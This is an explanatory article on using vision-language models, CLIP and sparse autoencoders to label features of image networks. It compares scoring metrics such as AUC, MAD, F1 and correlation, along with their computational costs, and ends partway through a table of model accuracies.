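# Automated labelling of neural features with vision-language models: accuracy, cost and run time

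## What a neural feature is and what labelling one involves

Automated feature labelling means using AI models to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. The network under study (here, one that takes in images) is the subject model. The model that writes the description is the explainer, and the word, phrase or sentence it writes is the label.

Labels can help researchers find and remove parts of a network that cause errors. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on photographs, half of which had the name of the object printed in the corner. They then tested it on photographs with a random, usually wrong, name printed there, and it got 58.8% right. They used automatic labels to find the parts of the network that reacted to writing. Deleting 13 of these parts raised accuracy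 by 4.9 percentage points. When they chose how many to delete without looking at the misleading photographs, the gain was 3.1 points. The network's weights don't show which parts respond to text, so the only way to find them is to look at what activates them.

### From activations to one number per image

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. A neuron is a unit in a layer that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero or a number close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that image. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output is useful, but nobody decides in advance what a neuron in a middle layer should respond to.

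Image networks complicate this because the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights over the whole image, producing a grid of activations that are high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. This grid is called a channel, and most papers, including *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), call the channel a neuron. A transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into square patches and updates a separate list of numbers for each patch at each layer. The part of Google's Gemma 3 that processes images uses 4,096 of these lists per picture.

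Either way, each photograph produces many activations, but ranking photographs requires a single number for each. The usual solution is to average the activations, over the grid for a channel or over the patches for a transformer. Some layers already hold a single number per neuron and need no averaging. Averaging loses information, because a strong response to a small object and a faint response to the entire background can have the same mean.

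### Why single neurons are often hard to label

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Hernandez and colleagues show one that fires on dog faces and cupcakes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show one that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They count these as generalisations, and it isn't always clear whether a neuron is polysemantic or represents one broad feature. Polysemantic neurons can contribute to classification errors. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron in one classifier that responded to both animals and vehicles, and they got the network to answer "amphibian" by pasting a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph.

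A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that a single neuron takes part in several concepts. If that is right, it is better to label directions, which are weighted mixes of a layer's neurons, than single neurons. From here on, "feature" means either a single neuron or a direction.

Most directions are not useful, however, so someone has to search for the ones that are. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with random mixtures of those channels. The mixtures carried exactly the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels.

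The standard search tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite the subject model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. Let $z$ be the list of numbers that a layer holds for one patch. The encoder computes

$$f(z) = \mathrm{TopK}(zW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

where $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned weights. The product gives one value per candidate feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all the others to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from what is left:

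$$\mathrm{SAE}(z) = f(z)W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $z$ and its reconstruction. Because only $k$ features can be active on any one patch, this error is lower when each feature represents something that recurs across images. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the $i$-th entry of $f(z)$ is its activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed this method on language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and researchers have since applied it to vision.

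In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of the part of Gemma 3 that processes images. They used the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 25 features active per patch. Training took about six hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). Of the 8,192 features, 7,690 were alive, meaning they fired at least once. The features are numbered but unlabelled, and each may or may not have a single meaning. The researchers tried three labelling methods on each live feature, and for about 5,000 features the best label passed their minimum scores. The rest may have had poor labels or no simple meaning.

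### The models that do the labelling

Three kinds of ready-made model recur in this field.

CLIP, from OpenAI, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Training on captioned images makes the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions, so a smaller angle between two vectors indicates a better match between text and image. CLIP does not generate text, so someone must supply the texts it compares with an image.

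A vision-language model (VLM), such as Gemma 3, joins a vision encoder, which is a network that processes images, to a language model. The language model receives the encoder's output along with the text of a question and answers in free text. Papers also call VLMs multimodal large language models.

Text-to-image models draw a new picture from a written description. Stable Diffusion, the one that labelling papers use most, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text. It is useful for labelling because it supplies pictures of whatever a label mentions, including things that the available photographs show only in their usual surroundings.

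### Labelling one feature in four steps

Suppose that feature 3,107 of an SAE fires on dog snouts, and that nobody knows this yet.

The first step is to record activations. A researcher picks a probing set, the images on which to measure the features, and runs each image through the subject model and the SAE. Each run gives the activations of all 8,192 features, so recording, like training the SAE, is done only once, however many features are to be labelled. With 50,000 photographs, the pooled results fill a table of about 410 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. In the column for feature 3,107, the photographs of cars and teapots have values near zero, and some close-ups of dogs have high ones.

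The next step is to choose the evidence for the label. The most common choice is the top-k images, the k images in the probing set with the highest values in the column. Hernandez and colleagues used 15, and Ferrando and colleagues used five. Sorting a column takes almost no compute. But five photographs of dogs facing the camera on a lawn could support the labels "dog", "snout", "pet" or "grass", so many methods also show where in each image the feature fires, by blacking out the other patches or laying a heatmap over the picture. In this example, that would narrow the label to "snout", but it would still miss a moderate response to bears if the first bear ranked fortieth. Some methods therefore use the whole column, and others skip photographs and feed the feature's direction straight into a VLM.

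CLIP can then label the feature by picking the best match from a list of words. It converts the list and the probing images into vectors once, and after that each feature takes only a little arithmetic. If the list has "dog" but not "snout", feature 3,107 gets the label "dog". The other way is to show the images to a VLM and ask what they have in common. It might write "dog snouts" or "a dog sitting on grass". The VLM has to read all the images again for every feature.

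Scoring checks whether the label predicts what the feature does. For the label "dog snout", a text-to-image model could generate ten pictures, and the researcher would run them through the subject model and compare the feature's activations with those on unrelated photographs. If the label were "dog", some of the pictures would show dogs from behind, the feature would stay near zero on those, and the score would drop. Generating pictures is slow and must also be repeated for every feature. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates pictures for each candidate label during its search, and the text-to-image model takes 88% of the computing time. Bai and colleagues choose among five candidate labels in a similar way, and they note that users can skip this step to save computation.

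### The units of cost, and why they matter

Papers measure these costs in several units that don't convert neatly into one another. The most abstract is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Ferrando and colleagues use a common rule of thumb: running a model once takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, where parameters are the model's learned numbers and tokens are the pieces of text or image that it reads or writes. Gemma 3's vision encoder has 400 million parameters and produces 4,096 tokens per picture, so one picture costs about 3.3 trillion operations. By the same rule, showing a VLM with $P$ parameters $k$ images costs

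$$2P\,(T_{\mathrm{prompt}} + k\,T_{\mathrm{img}} + T_{\mathrm{label}})$$

for each feature, where the $T$s count the tokens in the instructions, in one image and in the label. Images usually take up far more tokens than the instructions do, so five of them cost nearly five times as much as one.

GPU seconds are a more practical measure for a laboratory, but they depend on the chip and on how well the software uses it, so times from two papers are rarely directly comparable. The chip also needs enough memory to hold the models. Companies that rent out their models charge by the token, so the token count determines the price. Human judges must also be paid.

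Whatever the unit, the total for $F$ features is the one-time amount plus $F$ times the amount per feature. $F$ is large, and an SAE covers only one of a model's many layers. A method that needs one GPU minute per feature takes nearly six days for 8,192 features. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is a language model but gives an idea of how large $F$ can get. At one minute per feature, labelling them all would take a single GPU about 30 years. At that scale, savings on the probing set barely change the total, while an extra image or drawing per feature adds a lot.

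### Network Dissection and MILAN

Before general-purpose VLMs, labelling relied on people to record in advance what pictures show. Bau and colleagues merged several image collections into one called Broden, in which annotators had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. The concepts include 584 kinds of object, 234 object parts and 47 textures. Their method, Network Dissection, runs these images through the subject model and, for each channel, keeps only the places where the activation is in that channel's top 0.5%. It then measures the overlap between those places and each concept's marked area, as a share of the total area the two cover. The concept with the largest overlap becomes the label if the overlap exceeds 4%, which is a lenient threshold.

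Labelling takes only one pass over Broden and no training. Label quality varied with layer depth. Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether each label described most of a channel's top images, and counted only channels that people could interpret. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for simple shapes and textures. A concept missing from Broden cannot become a label, so a channel for dog snouts gets the right label only if "snout" or "muzzle" is among the 234 parts in Broden.

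Hernandez and colleagues wanted free descriptions in place of a fixed list. For about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, they showed the top 15 images, with the active regions highlighted, to three people each, and asked for one sentence on what the regions had in common. They paid $0.08 per answer, and an answer took around 30 seconds, which comes to some $4,800 and 500 hours of work for the whole set. On these answers they trained a captioning model, MILAN, that describes neurons nobody has annotated. It looks for the description $d$ that maximises

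$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is the set of highlighted regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use the description $d$ regardless of the neuron. The second term, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2, penalizes vague phrases that would fit any neuron.

On four networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to the human ones, and Network Dissection's between 0.21 and 0.25. The human annotators also differed widely from one another, with their agreement on the same measure averaging only 0.17 to 0.27 for those networks. But some of MILAN's errors were clear. It labelled a neuron for brass instruments, among other things, "noodle dishes", described sea life as "similar color patterns", and missed the cupcakes in the neuron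 for dog faces and cupcakes.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, attribute MILAN's limitation to its annotated dataset, which ties it to the kinds of image and neuron that the dataset covers. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that a captioner trained on so few examples does badly on cases unlike them. Their own method requires no training and uses off-the-shelf models, which users can replace when better ones come out. This avoids the cost of annotators, and most of the remaining cost is the computation that the models need for each feature.

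## How a label is scored

Extra computation per feature is worthwhile only if it improves the labels, so researchers need to measure label quality. For a few features, they know the correct label in advance and can compare the generated one with it. For the rest, they test how well the label predicts the feature's activations.

### Features with a known answer

Labels are easiest to check for the neurons in a classifier's last layer. A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 output neurons, one per class, and training pushes each neuron's output up on photographs of its class and down on the rest. The class name is therefore the right label, apart from the classifier's own mistakes, and it is already available. If a method produces "mug" for the class "coffee mug", researchers can give partial credit by using a text model to turn both phrases into vectors and measuring how close the vectors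 are.

Hidden neurons, unlike output neurons, are not trained to match a known target, and many of them are polysemantic. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) caution in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. A method that fails on output neurons is probably unreliable, but one that does well on them may still fail on hidden neurons.

Researchers can also build a synthetic neuron with a chosen rule, for example by using the output of an object detector as its activation. MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on neurons, was tested on such neurons. The rule can combine concepts, so that the neuron fires on either of two unrelated objects, which tests how well a method handles polysemantic neurons. But a synthetic neuron follows its rule closely, while real neurons also have weak and irregular responses that no short rule covers. Success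 on synthetic neurons shows that a method can recover the types of rules researchers thought of, but not that hidden features follow such rules.

To test hidden features directly, researchers need images that people have annotated with what is visible. They often use CUB, which has photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. A researcher runs the photographs through the subject model and looks for the annotation that best matches a feature's activations. As with Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection, this method can only find concepts that someone has annotated.

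The annotations can also be wrong or too specific. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for SAE features that matched the CUB attribute "orange upperparts". Three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the best-matching feature showed birds that lacked this attribute because their orange was on the underside. A labelling method that answered "orange plumage" would have described the feature correctly but still received a lower score.

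Another option is to compare a label with a sentence that a person wrote about the same neuron, as Hernandez and colleagues did to test MILAN. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that this is reliable because it assumes that each neuron has a single correct description. *CoSy* adds that annotators usually see only the images that activate the neuron most, so the comparison measures agreement about those images, not the rest of the neuron's behaviour.

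### AUC and MAD on generated images

Most hidden features have no known correct label, so a researcher scores a label by comparing two lists. The first holds the feature's activation $a_i$ on each image $i$. The second holds a number $c_i$, which is 1 if the image shows the concept in the label, 0 if it doesn't, and something in between if the judgement is uncertain. A score is a formula for how well the two lists agree. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 earlier, seemingly very different studies all fit this pattern. The studies differ in the formula and in the source of the $c_i$, and that source largely determines the cost. The images used for scoring should not be the ones from which the explainer wrote the label, or the score will be too high.

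The *CoSy* benchmark gets its $c_i$ by making new images. A text-to-image model, normally Stable Diffusion XL, draws $m$ pictures of whatever the label describes, and these count as 1. The controls, which count as 0, are $n$ photographs of all sorts of things, usually the validation images from the subject model's own dataset. Let $A_1$ be the feature's activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ its activations on the controls. The first score is

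$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 if $a$ is smaller than $b$ and 0 otherwise. This is the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the feature more than the control does. A random label gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values hardly affect it. The second score, the mean activation difference, does take size into account:

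$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_0}$$

Here $\bar b$ is the mean activation on the generated pictures, $\bar a$ is the mean activation on the controls, and $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. MAD has no upper limit.

Generating the images takes nearly all the computation for both scores, since every label can reuse the same control images. CoSy's own checks use 50 images per label. At that number, scoring one label for each of 8,192 features means generating 409,600 images and running each one through the subject model.

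The scores also depend on the quality of the text-to-image model's pictures. Kopf and colleagues tested five prompts with two such models on 50 ImageNet classes and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled real photographs. Detailed close-up prompts worked best for objects, while a plain "photo of" prompt worked better for scenes. They then compared how four classifiers' output neurons responded to generated and real pictures of the same class. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

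The most direct test of the two scores, AUC and MAD, used output neurons, where the true label is the class name. True labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four classifiers, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random class names. MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for true labels and close to zero for random ones. The scores therefore separate right labels from random ones, but this is an easy task because a random class name is usually far from the truth. The test doesn't cover nearly right labels, which real labelling methods produce more often.

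Abstract labels are also hard to score, because no text-to-image model can draw them reliably. MILAN sometimes produces labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing". Across the six networks in the benchmark, MILAN's mean AUC was at most 0.65. Kopf and colleagues think the vague wording contributed a lot to these low scores, but they also argue that a label nobody can picture is a poor explanation anyway.

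### A worked example

Feature 3,107, our earlier example, fires on dog snouts. Suppose its activations on five control photographs are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. Their mean is 1. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{4/(n-1)}=\sqrt{4/4}=1$. Three methods have each proposed a label, and a text-to-image model draws five pictures for each label.

| Label | Activations on its five pictures | Mean | AUC | MAD |
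|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog snout | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| pug snout | 8, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| dog | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 8, 9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Five pictures and five controls make 25 pairs. For "dog", the three pictures that show a face beat all five controls, which gives 15 wins. The other two, which show dogs from behind, win three pairs and two pairs. The total is 20 wins out of 25, or 0.8. Both scores are lower, as they should be, because the label is too broad.

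Neither AUC nor MAD penalises a label for leaving out some of what the feature responds to. For a feature that fires on the snouts of all dog breeds, "pug snout" is too narrow. But its pictures activate the feature more than the controls do in all 25 pairs, as do the pictures for "dog snout", so both labels get the maximum AUC of 1. MAD has no such maximum, but here it is wrongly higher for "pug snout", because pugs happen to activate the feature slightly more than the average dog.

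Zaigrajew and colleagues found that AUC often reached its maximum while their system was searching for labels, and they guided the search by the mean activation on the generated pictures. This gives a finer signal and needs no controls. In this example, "pug snout" would still score higher, by 9 to 8.

### Scores on ordinary photographs

A score can show that a label is too narrow only if it includes images that activate the feature but don't fit the label. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 held-out photographs, which the explainer never saw. Forty contain a dog, and the snout is visible in 20 of these. Four of those 20 show a pug. The feature is active on exactly the 20 photographs with a visible snout.

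Detection F1 treats the label as a prediction of whether the feature is active on each image. A true positive (TP) is an active image that shows the concept, a false positive (FP) shows the concept but isn't active, and a false negative (FN) is active without showing the concept. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

For "pug snout" there are 4 true positives and 16 false negatives, so F1 is 8/24, or 0.33. For "dog" there are 20 true positives and 20 false positives, so F1 is 0.67. "Dog snout" has an F1 of 1. The researcher must decide how high an activation has to be to count as active, and usually counts a fixed top percentage of the images. Oikarinen and colleagues note that one cut-off rarely suits every neuron.

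Calculating F1 requires a judgement on whether the label fits each photograph. Human annotations supply these judgements for the concepts they cover. For free-text labels, a VLM can answer questions such as "does this image show a dog snout?", but it must go through the photographs again for each new label. By the rule of thumb for estimating computation, a VLM with 4 billion parameters that handles 300 tokens per question needs about 240 trillion operations to judge 100 photographs. Even 100 may be far too few, because if a feature is active on one photograph in 1,000, a random hundred will usually contain no active images. The remedy is to include extra images with high activations and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Oikarinen and colleagues mention this correction as a way to save money, but leave the best sampling scheme to future work.

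Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap measure from Network Dissection. It works on parts of images. Let $M_a$ be the area where the feature is highly active and $M_c$ the area that shows the concept, each added up over all images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M_a\cap M_c|}{|M_a\cup M_c|}$$

Here $\cap$ marks the area the two share and $\cup$ the area they cover together. A feature that fires on the grass behind the dog would score badly on this measure, even if it picked out exactly the right photographs. The overlap is quick to compute, but most of the work is in making the concept masks, which requires either people to draw outlines or a segmentation model, a network that marks where an object is. When IoU and $F_1$ use the same data, $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so they always rank labels in the same order. Network Dissection's minimum IoU of 4% corresponds to an $F_1$ of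 0.08.

The correlation score needs no cut-off. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation over $N$ images,

$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the two lists. If the feature's activation is 1 on the 20 snouts and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 1 for "dog snout", 0.70 for "dog" and 0.44 for "pug snout". With real activations, the score also depends on whether the label fits the strong responses better than the weak ones.

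A model of the CLIP type can produce the $c_i$ with little computation. Zaigrajew and colleagues use SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, and take the similarity between each image and the label as $c_i$. Once SigLIP has encoded the images, a new label requires one short text encoding and one dot product per image. For 50,000 images and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the dot products take about 100 million operations, while Gemma 3's vision encoder takes 3.3 trillion for a single image. The weakness is that the label's score then depends on what SigLIP responds to. If SigLIP responds to the whole scene and the feature responds to a small detail, even a correct label will have a low correlation.

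A language model can also read the label and predict the activations, but this takes more computation. The method comes from research on language models, and Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted it to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They cut each image into a grid of 16 tiles, had a VLM caption every tile, and gave the captions to a language model together with the label. The language model predicted how active the feature would be on each tile, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. Each feature requires ten images, which produce 160 captions of up to 100 tokens each. Reading them takes a 12-billion-parameter model up to about 380 trillion operations, in addition to the computation used to write them.

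CLIP similarity is the cheapest score of all. It is the average similarity between the label and the images that activate the feature most:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in \text{top-}k}\cos(u_i,v)$$

where $u_i$ is CLIP's vector for image $i$, $v$ is its vector for the label, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With the image vectors in place, scoring a label takes one text encoding and $k$ small multiplications. But no image outside the top $k$ enters the formula, so the thousands of photographs of lawns that leave the feature inactive can't count against the label "dog on a lawn".

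### Sanity checks for the scores

Because so many scores are in use, Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of the scores themselves. Each test starts with a neuron and the correct list of $c_i$ for its concept, then introduces errors into the list. The missing labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. The altered list describes the neuron less well, so the score should fall.

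A score passes if, in every test, it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons, after the scores are rescaled to a common range. The tests used real neurons from vision and language models, in eight settings, and simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly and fire on anything from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell.

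| Score | Missing labels, real neurons | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real neurons | Extra labels, simulated | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 99.99 | 100 | no |
| MAD | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | no |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | no |
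| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | no |

Of the 18 scores tested, only two others pass. One is cosine similarity between the two lists, which is close to correlation but changes if the neuron's average activation shifts. The other is the area under the precision-recall curve, which statisticians use for rare events.

AUC and MAD both fail the missing labels test, as the worked example suggests. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version of AUC "inverse AUC" and use "AUC" for a different score, which fails the extra labels test. They don't divide MAD by the controls' standard deviation, but doing so wouldn't help when two labels share the same controls, because both scores would be divided by the same number.

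These failures happen because the features fire rarely. In the set of 1,000 photographs, the four pugs are compared with 996 other images, of which only 16 show another dog's snout. If ties count as half a win, "pug snout" still has an AUC of 0.992. For a feature that fires on one image in 1,000, removing half the correct labels lowers AUC by only about 0.00025. SAE features are designed to fire rarely, so they are the features for which AUC is worst at detecting a label that is too narrow.

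Recall, the share of active images that show the concept, has the opposite problem. "Animal" gets perfect recall for a feature that fires only on dogs. People measure recall when they judge whether a label fits a neuron's top images. CLIP similarity on top images also leaves out inactive images, so it probably shares this weakness to some extent, though Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test it. Adding a few random images doesn't fix the problem. Even correlation fails the extra labels test when half the images are the most active ones and half are random.

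Randomly damaged lists seem to be a reasonable substitute for real mistakes. When the researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories, they got essentially the same results. Missing labels also correspond to a common error, which is naming only one of the concepts that a polysemantic neuron fires on. For the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, the label "dog face" is too narrow but could still have an AUC very close to 1.

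Replacing AUC with F1 isn't enough to repair CoSy. Generated pictures count as 1 and all controls as 0, but some controls may also show the concept and nobody has checked, so the image annotations are incomplete from the start. A metric sensitive to missing annotations would lower the scores of good labels. Generated pictures therefore need a metric that ignores missing annotations, but such a metric can't detect labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest either having a model judge the concept on all images, or using generated pictures for precision (how often the feature fires when the concept is present) and ordinary photographs for recall, then combining the two into F1. Both options add the cost of judging photographs to the cost of generating pictures.

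They also compared the scores on neurons with known concepts, by scoring every neuron against every label in a list and measuring how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. On this measure, 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and CoSy's AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70. Precision, which fails the missing labels test, reached 0.80, almost the same as F1. So passing the two checks doesn't guarantee a large advantage, at least on these neurons, most of which are in final layers. Correlation has a clearer lead, perhaps because it uses the full activations, while F1 reduces them to active or inactive.

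The choice of score can change which method looks best. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four labelling methods on two networks trained to recognise scenes, and the method with the highest AUC came second on correlation on both networks. The correlations were also very low. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the best method had a mean AUC of 0.97 and a mean correlation of 0.08. Part of the gap may come from SigLIP's noisy judgements, and part from neurons that respond to many things besides what the label describes, but we can't tell from these two numbers alone how much each contributes.

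### Do vision SAE features match human concepts?

All these scores are meant to measure the quality of a label, but a low score may be caused by the feature itself. If a feature has no simple meaning, no explainer can label it correctly, and money spent on a better explainer is wasted. SAEs are supposed to produce features with a single meaning, and two studies from 2026 tested whether they do in vision models.

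Chiaburu and colleagues used the correlation score with captions and a language model. They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE designs, three vision models and three image collections, and scored 200 selected features in each. The mean correlation per SAE ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions among the tiles for one SAE as a control, its mean fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the score reflects a real link between labels and activations, though the link is weak in most of the SAEs. All 27 reconstructed the vision model's activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, so good reconstruction is not evidence of interpretable features.

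Mean scores varied widely with the SAE design. They were 0.02 to 0.16 for TopK SAEs, 0.15 to 0.35 for standard SAEs, and 0.28 to 0.43 for a design that picks features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. The poor TopK result may not apply to Ferrando and colleagues' TopK SAE for Gemma 3, where 0.3% of features were active at once, compared with about a fifth in these TopK SAEs.

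Low scores could also come from the scoring itself. A caption of one tile loses visual detail, the label may be too generic, and the language model may predict badly from a good label. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these errors apart from poor features. They ran a small study in which 16 people did the same task for two features. Across 14 images, the people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This gives the method some support, but the interval is wide and the study covered only two features. The language model did better than the average person on both. The test images are half top images and half random ones. Correlation failed the extra labels test with this kind of sample, so some of the higher scores may belong to labels that are too broad.

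Cheaper measures of interpretability don't help settle the matter either. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their caption-based score with six standard measures, including sparsity, reconstruction quality and a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another. Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, two of them in the opposite direction to what theory predicts. None of the three pairs included the caption-based score.

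Klotz and colleagues started from the human annotations in CUB and COCO, rather than from feature labels, and looked for the SAE features that best matched each concept by F1. Because an SAE may split a concept over several features, such as one for stripes and one for bellies, they also allowed small groups of features. The procedure picks the best feature, sets aside the images it accounts for, and looks for another feature to cover the rest, stopping when F1 no longer improves. Groups of up to three did better than single features for all four SAE designs they tried. An accurate label for one feature in such a group can therefore describe only part of a concept.

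Chance matches are a serious problem in this kind of search. Even an SAE with random, untrained weights has features that happen to fit some concepts, and its best matches improve as the number of features grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score. After this correction, the mean F1 for one design trained on COCO was 0.34 with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. Trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones, so their matches are not just due to chance, but they scored well below a simple classifier given the vision model's complete output. That output contains the information about the concepts, but the SAEs isolate only part of it in individual features or small groups of features.

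A feature can match a concept for the wrong reason. One that seemed to represent "sports ball" turned out to fire on tennis scenes, with or without a ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in a single respect. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checks, partly by hand, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score is

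$$\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is the average change in whether the matched features fire when the edit adds their concept, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is the same when the edit removes it. It was near zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained ones. The monosemanticity score, by contrast, barely distinguished trained SAEs from random numbers.

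Features matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, which the researchers consider low. Faulty edits may explain some of these changes. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected about a tenth.

As the number of SAE features grew, the matches by F1 often kept improving while the response to edits got worse. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's output for birds, F1 rose up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. At a fixed price per feature, labelling 2,048 features costs four times as much as labelling 512, and the extra features may be less trustworthy, judging by the response to edits. The decline was milder with another vision model, DINOv2, and one SAE design improved with size on that model, so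 no single number of features is best in every case.

Neither study gives the share of features that have a correct label. Klotz and colleagues search for features to fit each concept, so features that fit none of the concepts don't enter the average. They suggest that some of these features may represent low-level patterns or backgrounds that annotators didn't record. Chiaburu and colleagues report averages over selected features. Ferrando and colleagues come closest to giving this share, with an acceptable label for about 65% of live features, but that figure depends on the minimum scores they chose.

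## How accurately VLMs of different sizes name image regions with known labels

A VLM can give the wrong label to a feature with a simple meaning if it can't name what the pictures show. Researchers can test this ability without any features by asking a VLM to name a region of a photograph that people have already labelled. Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters this way in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, without training them for the task.

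The evaluation used three annotated image collections, which together have 633,535 labelled regions. PASCAL-Part has 20 kinds of object and 89 kinds of part. ADE20K covers many kinds of scene and has about 3,000 labels. LIP contains photographs of people, with 19 kinds of body part or clothing.

The researchers cropped each photograph to the region's bounding box plus a fixed margin, then resized the crop to 512 by 512 pixels. They asked the model to label the object in the red box with a single word, chosen from a list of the collection's labels plus "unknown". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the annotators' label exactly, so "dog" was marked wrong for a region labelled "muzzle".

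The researchers considered ADE20K's list too long for a prompt, so there the model could answer with any single word. A text-embedding model then turned the answer $w$ and every label $c$ in the list $D$ into vectors, and a program picked the closest label:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in D}\cos\big(e(w),e(c)\big)$$

Here $e(\cdot)$ is the vector for a word. With this method, "couch" can count as "sofa". If the closest label had a similarity below 0.60, the answer became "unknown". The researchers tried thresholds between 0.50 and 0.75 and chose 0.60 because it gave the best agreement with the true labels. Choosing the threshold this way may make the ADE20K scores slightly too high.

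### Accuracy and memory

The table gives the percentage of regions that each model named correctly.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Memory (GB) | PASCAL-Part objects | PASCAL-Part parts | ADE20K objects | ADE20K parts | LIP parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7 | 4.7 | 62.2 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 8 | 79.2 | 37.7 | 14.2 | 21.6 | 38.4 |
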